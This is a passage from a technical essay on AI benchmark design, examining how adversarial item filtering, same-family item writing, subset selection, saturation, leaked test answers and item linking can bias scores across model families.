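The models in the 2021 experiments were small by today's standards, and each filter used only one of them. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used a panel of five current models to select sentences for a grammar test in 30 languages. Three linguists for each language wrote sentences, some correct and some with an error, that they hoped an AI model would misjudge. A sentence qualified if at least two of the five models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it without knowing which models had misjudged it, and an objection from either removed it. The final test has 100 sentences for each language, half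 of them with errors. These were chosen from the remaining sentences mainly by how many panel models had misjudged them.

Burkert and colleagues then checked whether this had disadvantaged the panel's families. For Meta, for example, they kept only the sentences that at least two of the four panel models from other developers had gotten wrong, and scored every model again on those. The reduced sets are easier for all models, so the useful figure is how much more a family's score rises than the scores of all other models. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0.

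| Family | Panel model | Sentences left, of 3,000 | Extra rise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

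Three families (xAI, Meta and DeepSeek) had a clear disadvantage, and it extended to models that had not been on the panel. xAI's panel model, Grok 4.1 Fast, is not on the leaderboard, so the whole xAI effect comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Meta's extra rise was 0.116 without its panel model, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek's was 0.058 without DeepSeek V3.1.

OpenAI's models were at no disadvantage. They did slightly worse, relative to the others, on the sentences that had qualified without GPT-4o. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is much older than OpenAI's leading models, which may no longer share its errors. The effect on Google's models was small, even though each linguist had instructions to include at least five sentences that fooled Gemini 3 Flash. Models in some families seem to share blind spots much more than models in others.

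Burkert and colleagues call the Google effect immaterial because it is smaller than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04 in a single model's score. That is reasonable for most comparisons, but a disadvantage of 0.02 could decide which model ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 share the highest score on the test, 0.36, and Anthropic had no model on the panel.

The check probably understates the effect. Of the validated sentences that had fooled two panel models, 62% entered the final test, compared with 81% of those that had fooled three. A sentence that fooled Llama 4 Maverick and two other models was therefore more likely to be included than one that fooled only the other two. Rescoring the final test cannot restore sentences left out in this way, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the selection from the full pool of candidates.

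They also gave five models 541 valid sentences that were not in the test and that at most one panel model had gotten wrong.

| Model | Sentences that fooled at most one panel model | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

Claude Fable 5 shares first place on the main test and is 0.18 ahead of GPT-5.5 High. On the other sentences it comes fourth, though only 0.02 behind the second-placed model, a gap that could be chance. This second set has its own selection effect, because it consists of sentences that at least four of the five panel models judged correctly, although Burkert and colleagues describe it as free of adversarial selection. Like the items that A1 solved, it should favour the panel's families, including Google and OpenAI, over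 Anthropic. A random draw from all the valid sentences would give a more neutral comparison.

Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert questions, also excludes questions that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could answer during screening. If models in the same family share blind spots, the exam puts later models from these three developers at a disadvantage against models from developers such as xAI and DeepSeek. Scores alone are not enough to detect this, since a family may also score low because its models know less. Measuring the effect would require a check like the one for the grammar test, using a record of which models failed each question.

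### Items written by a model's own family

AI models now write test items as well as filtering them. A model family may do better on items written by its own models, perhaps because the writer and the test-taker learned from similar data. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and ten models answer them. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the quality checks. Across all subjects, same-family effects were measurable but mostly modest.

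For English-language computer science, the researchers added models from the Claude and Grok families and published results for each family. Most families did slightly better on their own questions than on other families' questions, but Qwen did 3.1 percentage points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse. Zheng and colleagues warn that a family may simply write harder questions. They also report how often the answering models as a whole got each family's questions right, which allows a rough correction. The third column below shows how much easier, on average, a family's questions were than other families' questions. The last column subtracts this from the family's own gap, using unrounded figures.

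| Family | Accuracy on own questions minus others' | How much easier its questions were for all models | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

After this correction, seven of the eight families are within 1.2 points of zero. Qwen's apparent disadvantage disappears, because its questions were hard for all the families. Only Claude still has a large gap, in the opposite direction from what people might suspect. That gap is based on one model's answers to 243 questions, and its accuracy on them has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The correction is also imprecise, because the figures in the third column leave out questions that needed an AI judge.

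Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, found a similar pattern in safety scores on a Japanese test of medical ethics. Claude models scored lower on items that a Claude model had written, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. The families whose models had filtered the questions did not score significantly higher than other general-purpose models, but that comparison included only three models from outside those families.

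In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) combined writing and filtering items in one procedure. One model writes an item, such as a paragraph with a sentence that doesn't belong. A second model checks that the item is sound, and a third tries to solve it. If the third model succeeds, the first writes a harder version; otherwise, the item joins the test. In the main experiment, a single model played all three roles. Yoa and colleagues made four tests of 700 items this way, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

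None of these models did much worse than the others on its own test, though each might have been expected to do badly, as A1 did. Compared with the average of the other three models on the same test, GPT-4o scored the same on its own items, Claude 0.2 points higher, Gemini 0.9 lower and Llama 1.2 lower. This is probably because the filter was weak. These models solved between 44% and 72% of the items in their own tests, whereas a model that had failed every item would score close to zero. If the writer repeatedly fails to produce a sound harder version, the procedure keeps the previous one, which the model has usually solved. The result is therefore weak evidence about tests that keep only items the model failed.

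Yoa and colleagues use an index to argue that no family had an advantage. The index is the average score of a family's models on that family's test minus the average score of all the other models. They report −0.5 for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini, 2.0 for Claude and −0.6 for Llama, but applying the same formula to the scores in their paper gives 13.9, −4.8, −9.1 and 4.3. The published values therefore cannot support the claim that there was no family bias. The recalculated values don't prove favouritism either, because the index also depends on how strong a family's models are. One Claude model, for instance, scored below 25% on all four tests.

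For some pairs of models, the result depended on which model was used to make the items. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points on items made with GPT-4o, but trailed it by nearly 3 points on items made with Llama 3.3 70B.

An AI model that grades answers could also favour models from its own developer. The grammar test by Burkert and colleagues has a companion translation test, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade every answer from 1 to 5. Each judge's marks for its own developer's models were on average 0.18 to 0.36 points higher than its marks for other models. But when the researchers compared each judge's mark with the other two judges' marks for the same answer, the average advantage shrank to 0.025 points. Nearly all of the original gap therefore reflected how well the models translated. This method would not detect a preference that all three judges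 shared.

### Subsets that predict the full score

Testers who want a shorter test look for items whose results can represent those of many others. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares one way of finding them, the anchor method, with several alternatives. In the anchor method, a program uses the panel's results on the full test to group items that largely the same models solved. It then picks the most central item in each group as the anchor and weights it by the size of the group.

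Suppose 1,000 items fall into groups of 500, 300 and 200. A new model that solves the first and third anchors but not the second gets an estimated score of 70%. Real subsets have many more anchors, since even 5% of a 1,000-item test is 50 items.

The estimate depends on the new model doing about equally well on all the items in a group, as each panel model did. The group of 300 might contain 150 law questions and 150 statistics questions, because every panel model was either good at both subjects or bad at both. A model from a new family might know statistics but no law. If the anchor is a law question, the model gets no credit for the 150 statistics questions it could answer, and its estimated score is 15 points too low. If the anchor is a statistics question, the estimate is 15 points too high. Every model in the family with the same strengths would get the same error.

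Bowyer and colleagues treat the task as a regression problem. They choose some items, then fit a formula that predicts the full score from the results on those items. They choose the items one at a time, using a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). Each new item should have results that are closely related to the panel's full scores but overlap little with the results on the items already chosen.

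With 30 panel models and 5% of the items, their method predicted full scores more accurately than earlier methods and ranked the models better. It did less well with very small panels. It was more likely than the others to choose the same items when the panel changed. Replacing the anchor method's weighted average with a fitted formula made that method more accurate too, so some of the improvement came from the formula rather than the choice of items.

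But the formula also comes from the panel. It might give an item a large weight because the panel models that solved it usually did well on the whole test. A new family may have learned to solve that item without the other skills those models had, and the formula would then overrate the family. The same concern applies to whole benchmarks, including the five-benchmark core that Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected.

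Items that every panel model fails are a particular problem because their results don't vary within the panel. As a result, mRMR gives them zero relevance to the full score, and the anchor method puts them all in one group. If 200 of 1,000 items are like this and form their own group, a new model that solves 100 of them will get credit for either 200 or none, depending on whether it solves the anchor item. Filtering for failures keeps these items, but selecting for prediction may lose nearly all the information in them, even though they show most directly whether a new model can do something that no panel model could.

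A subset can also seem to apply more widely than it does. One collection that Bowyer and colleagues used has results for 448 models from a public leaderboard. Such models are often closely related, so if researchers split them at random into a panel and a test group, most test models will probably have relatives on the panel. Good predictions then mainly show that the subset works for families the panel already covers.

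A stricter test leaves out a whole family when choosing the items and fitting the formula, then predicts that family's scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out a model's relatives in this way, their predictions of whole-benchmark scores did not get clearly worse. That is encouraging, but a family's peculiarities on single items partly cancel out when averaged over a whole benchmark, and they are likely to cancel out less over a subset of 50 items.

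A random subset avoids this bias because no family's results affect which items are chosen. If a tester draws 100 of 1,000 items at random, the standard error is about 4.7 points for a model that solves half of the full test, whatever its family. Suppose that a selected subset of the same size has a typical error of only 2 points for families on the panel, but also underrates an absent family by 5 points. The typical error for that family is then √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points, slightly more than with the random subset. Drawing more random items would reduce the error further, but adding more items selected using the same panel might leave much of the 5-point bias.

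### Safeguards for choosing items

The most obvious safeguard against filtering that is unfair to one family is a mixed panel of models. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models, although this requires running more models and would not stop the filter from favouring items on which people disagree. The grammar test does something similar by keeping a sentence only if two out of five models misjudge it. But a mixed panel mainly makes conditions more equal among the families on it. If the tester in the first example kept the 300 items that both A1 and B1 failed, both models would score 0%. A model from a third family that solved 120 of the 300 would score 40%, even if it was no better on the full test.

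Testers can also choose panel models that they don't intend to rank. Burkert and colleagues left the developers' strongest models off the panel so that the test would not be built around those models' weaknesses. This precaution has limits, since in their results the disadvantage of Grok 4.1 Fast extended to newer Grok models.

Leaving one family at a time out of the item selection shows which families are still at a disadvantage. For a filtered test this takes little work, because the testers only rescore answers they already have. They could also permanently score each family on items chosen without using its results, but then the families would take different tests, and differences between the items could again look like differences between the models. It is simpler to keep the common test and publish the size of each family's disadvantage next to its score.

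People outside the project can run such a check only if the testers disclose the exact version of each panel model, the rule for keeping an item, and each panel model's result on each item. Testers can do this without publishing the items. Burkert and colleagues keep their test sentences private but name the five panel models and describe the selection rule. Disclosure matters just as much when testers remove items for being too easy, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience, because an item that is easy for one family may not be for another.

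People should check the items that survive a filter, since items with wrong answer keys accumulate among them. In the grammar project, the linguists' checks removed about one sentence in six. The linguists didn't know which models had failed on a sentence, so they couldn't judge it more leniently because it was hard for AI.

Finally, testers can set aside a random portion of the items before any model's results influence the selection. If the models rank differently on the filtered items than on the random ones, by more than chance would explain, the filter may have disadvantaged some families, or the harder items may require skills that the easier ones don't. The random items alone can't show which. If a family's deficit disappears on equally hard items selected using other families' models, the filter is the more likely cause.

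## Keeping a battery fixed while models change

A battery that is fair to every model family when it is released may become unfair within months, even if its items stay the same. Swadesh's list goes out of date far more slowly. At the retention rate that he and Lees estimated, 86% per thousand years, a language replaces about one of the 100 words every 70 years, so the languages compared with a list from 1955 are nearly the same today. Speakers also have no reason to change their words to suit the list. Governments have sometimes replaced loanwords on purpose, as Turkey's did in the 1930s, but not to change a cognate percentage.

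AI developers release new models every few months, can study the public benchmarks, and win customers with high scores. The meaning of a score can therefore change even when the items in a battery stay fixed. Models may become so good that the items no longer distinguish between them, the answers may leak into training data, or developers may deliberately train models to do well on the test.

### Saturation

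A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the models. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fit to whole benchmarks, models with capabilities of 2 and 3 should score 38% and 62% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 1. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 0, they should score 88% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 7.

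This works against whichever family is ahead. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder SuperGPQA, they were more than 20 points apart. The two models would have looked equal on GPQA alone, though some of the gap on SuperGPQA may come from its wider range of subjects.

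In a battery with several parts, saturation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a battery averages mathematics and coding scores, and family X leads by 20 points in mathematics while family Y leads by 10 in coding. X ranks first. A year later, both families score 98% in mathematics and Y still leads by 10 points in coding, so Y ranks first. Mathematics no longer affects the order, even though the published weights are the same and X may be as far ahead as ever on harder mathematics.

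A test can lose its calibration well before it saturates. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, includes a question set whose items were chosen so that models available on August 24, 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard were above that band, and the best scored 91.6%. The items still separated the models very well, but a score that had meant "near the top" in August no longer did.

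### Leaked answers

Public test items end up on web pages and in code collections, and developers train their models on both. A model trained on an item may answer it from memory. Because developers use different training data, the same leak can raise one family's scores more than another's.

One way to look for leaks is to show a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, and given the first 40%, it did so for 39.2%. Given the first 80%, its continuation contained the right answer 63.8% of the time, even though the missing end of a problem often states what to find.

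These tests can produce false positives and false negatives, which are the subject of *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026). A model could complete a short, predictable ending without having trained on the problem, or it could have trained on the problem but be unable to reproduce it.

Altering the items slightly can help show whether a model has memorised them. In a test for memorised text, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Pythia-1.4B scored 1.3%. Three other models also showed signs of leakage, but to a lesser degree than Falcon3. Every model scored zero on a version that kept the wording of the problems but redefined the arithmetic operators.

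Estimating how many points a leak adds to a score is harder. *DCR* (2025) estimates a contamination rate for each model and reduces its score by that proportion. Qwen2.5-3B scored 50.7% on GSM8K with an estimated contamination of 27.1%, which gives an adjusted score of 37.0%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% with an estimated contamination of 36.1%, which gives 38.0%, so its lead over the smaller model shrinks from nearly nine points to one. The InstructLM family showed no contamination and scored only about 5%, so the adjustment narrows Qwen's lead over it but does not remove it. The method is crude, since a model might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway.

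Leaks also affect the largest developers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects. For some tasks, all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had been trained on a task were also more likely to pass it, because some automatic checks require details that the task description leaves out. The Decoder lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview among the models that could reproduce fixes. It adds that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in dropping the benchmark, because a leaked benchmark can make its rivals look better, especially those with open models.

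If the leak had raised every family's score equally, the ranking would not have changed. OpenAI's evidence shows that three families had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not which family's score rose most as a result.

### Training towards the test

A developer can also optimise for a benchmark without leaked answers. It can collect thousands of similar problems, train the model on the expected answer format, or try several versions and report only the best score. Practice on similar problems may give the model a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests, but selective reporting adds no skill. Some model families gain more than others because their developers choose different targets and have different budgets.

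Ho and colleagues tested whether such efforts distort their estimates of capability. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had publicly reported a score on it. Benchmarks that none of these developers report tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine optimized-for benchmarks that remained with the ten others that had scores for the most models.

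They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set. Because the two scales need a common reference point, they put one benchmark in both sets, and repeated the calculation with a different shared benchmark each time. On average, capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for set. At 0.55 units a year, this is about two and a half months of progress. (The paper says a sixth of a year, which would be two months.)

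To test whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark and measured the resulting gaps. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This is reassuring about the overall pace of progress but doesn't help much with close comparisons. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and 0.12 units is more than half the distance that separated the ten best models. The definition is also loose, because a developer can report a score without having trained for the test, or train for a test and never report the score. The 0.12 is also an average over all models, so it could still be small if one family gained 0.3 units from optimisation and several others gained nothing. Calculating the gap separately for each family would address the question more directly,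 though with even less data.

### Changing the items: METR's time horizons

Replacing old items deals with saturation and some leaks, but it can also change the results for models that have not changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gives figures for one such revision in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It reports each model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To calculate this, METR measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

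In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and corrected the descriptions or human times of 53 others, so only 102 tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These are the estimates for seven of the models that METR measured on both suites:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
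|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the distances between them changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the time horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The estimates for recent models rose and those for the GPT-4 models fell, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with time horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

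The two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, gained more than any of the three Claude models. Five models are too few to establish whether this is a family effect, and the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes. METR also switched testing software at the same time, but when it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the results hardly differed (116 and 119 minutes for o3). The change of tasks and random variation therefore explain most of the changes in results.

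METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The objection from judgement applies here too, because the old and new suites were both defensible but gave different estimates of the rate of progress.

METR's February progress report (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. A month later, METR (2026) warned that saturation was making the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

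### Linking new items to old ones

Testers can add items without starting a new scale if some models answer both the old items and the new ones. Old items with known difficulties serve as anchors. For example, suppose all items have a discrimination of 1, and a reference model solves half of the anchors, which have a difficulty of 0. The model's ability is then also 0. If it solves 27% of a new batch, those items have a difficulty of 1. A later model that solves half of the new batch has an ability of 1 on the old scale, even if it is never tested on the anchors.

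Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, developed this into a procedure for test collections that keep growing:

1. Fit an item response model to the first dataset, using the answers of a panel of reference models.
2. Choose representative items from it as anchors, much as the anchor method does.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate the difficulty and discrimination of its items without changing those of the existing anchors, then choose anchors from it too.
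4. Give a new model only the anchors, and predict its scores on the full datasets.

Because the old values never change, earlier results stay comparable and nobody has to retest the earlier models each time a dataset arrives. Re-estimating everything instead shifts the whole scale and takes more work with each addition.

Habba and colleagues tried this with 395 models on the six datasets of a public leaderboard, and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, predicted scores were typically within 2 to 3 percentage points of the real ones. Much of that accuracy comes from asking 100 questions. On the leaderboard, the predicted order of the models correlated at 0.94 with the true order, compared with 0.91 for 100 random items scored by plain accuracy. With 25 items per dataset, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82. On MMLU, the two methods tied at 0.98 with 100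 items, but several of its subjects have barely more than 100 questions.

The method also needs a large panel of reference models. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models, and predictions became reliable only with about 100.

The main assumption is that anchors keep their difficulty. If the anchors in the simple case leak and the reference model now solves 73% of them from memory, its estimated ability is 1 instead of 0. The new batch's estimated difficulty is then 2 instead of 1, and every later model that takes the batch scores one unit too high. If the anchors leak to only one family, that family's models score too high whenever they answer them. An anchor with DIF causes a similar error even without a leak, because no single difficulty is right for all families.

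Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order to imitate a growing collection, so their experiment can't show whether anchors chosen with today's models will have the same difficulty for models two years from now. Testers can look for anchors that have become much easier than the others, but if all the anchors leaked to the same extent, this comparison wouldn't detect it.

Anchors can also become too easy as models improve. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) links 64 benchmarks into one scale, using whole benchmarks as anchors. By its measure, HellaSwag saturated in 2023, a set of hard mathematics problems in 2025, and a mock version of a mathematics competition in 2026. A saturated anchor can still link older models, but it can't distinguish between two strong ones. A long chain of links therefore depends on intermediate models that were tested on both an older benchmark and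 a newer one, when neither was too easy or too hard for them.

### Choosing items for each model

In the adaptive test by Hofmann and colleagues, a program selects items from a large pool with known difficulties. It chooses the item that gives the most information at the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and chooses again. The next item is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends after a set number of items or when the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, the number of items needed varied from about 20 early in its training to more than 80 midway through.

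Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. They judged it partly by whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same ability. They also measured how erratically scores changed from one point in training to the next. The comparison included three published ways of choosing a fixed subset, Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and metabench. Lower figures are better throughout.

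| Fixed subset | Items per benchmark | Error in rank: fixed | Error in rank: adaptive | Jumpiness: fixed | Jumpiness: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Adaptive tests were much better when there were few items. In practice they predicted ranks no better than the best fixed subset did, though their scores were far steadier. Most of the improvement in rank prediction came from the scoring rather than the choice of items. With 100 random items, the error was 16.9 using plain accuracy and 10.6 using an item response model. Adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.7. A fixed test can use the same scoring and so get about three quarters of that improvement.

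The experiment is especially well suited to adaptive testing because a model can do almost nothing early in training and a lot by the end. Rival models released in the same month differ much less, so a fixed set of the right difficulty would be at less of a disadvantage against an adaptive test.

Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while adaptive selections contained 0.01. Items with a wrong answer key tend to separate strong models from weak ones poorly, so the program seldom picks them.

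It can also postpone saturation, but only as far as the item pool allows. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items no panel model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than every panel model soon reaches these items, which the program can't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the item response model with results from newer models.

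### Writing new items on demand

When a model is too strong or too weak for the whole pool, a tester needs new items. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a program to write them. In the method's instruction-following test, each item combines a simple writing request with constraints such as a length limit. Nine reference models attempted each item 40 times, and the researchers kept 183 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time.

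A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the nine reference models, the program tries new combinations of requests and constraints. It tends to add constraints when the model passes too easily and use fewer when the model fails too often. The program continues until it has about 50 items that the model passes roughly half the time. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which places those items on the old scale, as linking does.

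Wang and colleagues tried this on five models from families outside the panel. On instruction following, only Falcon-H1R-7B fell outside the panel's range, with an estimated ability of 1.38 compared with 0.96 for the strongest reference model. After 49 new items, its estimate rose to 1.76. In five similar cases from the other tests, which cover refusals and resistance to flattery or pressure, the new items moved the estimate by 0.01 to 0.32.

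Nobody knows these models' true abilities, so the results can't show that the new estimates are better. The estimates are also less precise than their published standard errors suggest. For Falcon-H1R-7B, combining the new items with all 183 old ones gives an ability estimate of 1.76, but combining them with only the old items that the adaptive test had used gives 1.99. The standard errors, 0.03 and 0.04, are calculated as if the items' difficulties were known exactly, which leaves out much of the uncertainty.

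The panel also limits how high a difficulty the tester can measure. If a new model had an ability of 5, suitable items would have a difficulty of about 5, and the strongest reference model would pass them 1.7% of the time. In 40 attempts, it would succeed less than once on average, which is too rarely to distinguish a difficulty of 5 from one of 6. The tester would then need a stronger panel, linked to the old one.

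Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether difficulties are stable. They removed each of the nine reference models in turn and recalibrated the items. The order of difficulty barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.978. Typical items moved by about 0.1 units, but one in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52 units, depending on the test. A shift of 0.5 units can raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 62%. The typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling noise alone would produce, so item difficulty depends to some extent on which models are on the panel, even within one generation of models.

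*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* describes a method that relies less on a panel for each new item. One model is trained to predict a question's difficulty from its text, and another to write questions of a requested difficulty. The method was tested on 22 benchmarks and 183 models. The predictions take little compute, but a question can be harder for one family than the prediction from its text.

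Fresh items are the best protection against leaked answers, because a model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained. They protect less well against optimisation, because a developer who knows that the test consists of requests for writing that meets set constraints can train a model on millions of similar requests.

### What a permanent list still offers

Fixed and adaptive tests reduce the number of items by similar amounts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* compared them on six safety benchmarks, using some models to calibrate the items and ten others to check the rankings. Adaptive selection reduced the number of items by 80% to 99.9% on every benchmark where it could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test. Fixed subsets that every model could take reduced it by 80% to 99.8%. On AIR-Bench 2024, the adaptive test needed about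 six of the 5,694 items per model.

A rank correlation of 0.90 is a lenient standard for comparing closely matched models, though. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Either kind of short test might therefore separate strong models from weak ones while getting every close pair wrong.

The stronger argument for a fixed list is that outsiders can check it. Anyone with the items, the models' answers and the answer key can recalculate a score, and when someone finds an error in the key, the correction applies to every model. To check an adaptive result, an auditor also needs each item's difficulty and discrimination, the selection program and the order of the questions. Under adaptive testing, two models may also have few items in common, which removes the extra precision of a paired comparison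 and makes their measured difference depend on whether the item response model is right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that two earlier benchmarks of this kind, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, did not report how well their item response models fitted the data.

These drawbacks matter less to a developer following one model through training than to a buyer choosing between two families. The buyer may prefer a fixed list that everyone can inspect, but the list also has to be new enough to separate the candidates and private enough to limit leaks. Keeping the list private makes it harder for outsiders to check, so a tester can't have both full privacy and full outside inspection.

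Whichever design a tester chooses, old and new results stay comparable only if some models are tested on both versions, which is possible only while the older models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its first suite. Some of the others were not important enough to justify the work, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some were no longer available outside the companies that made them.
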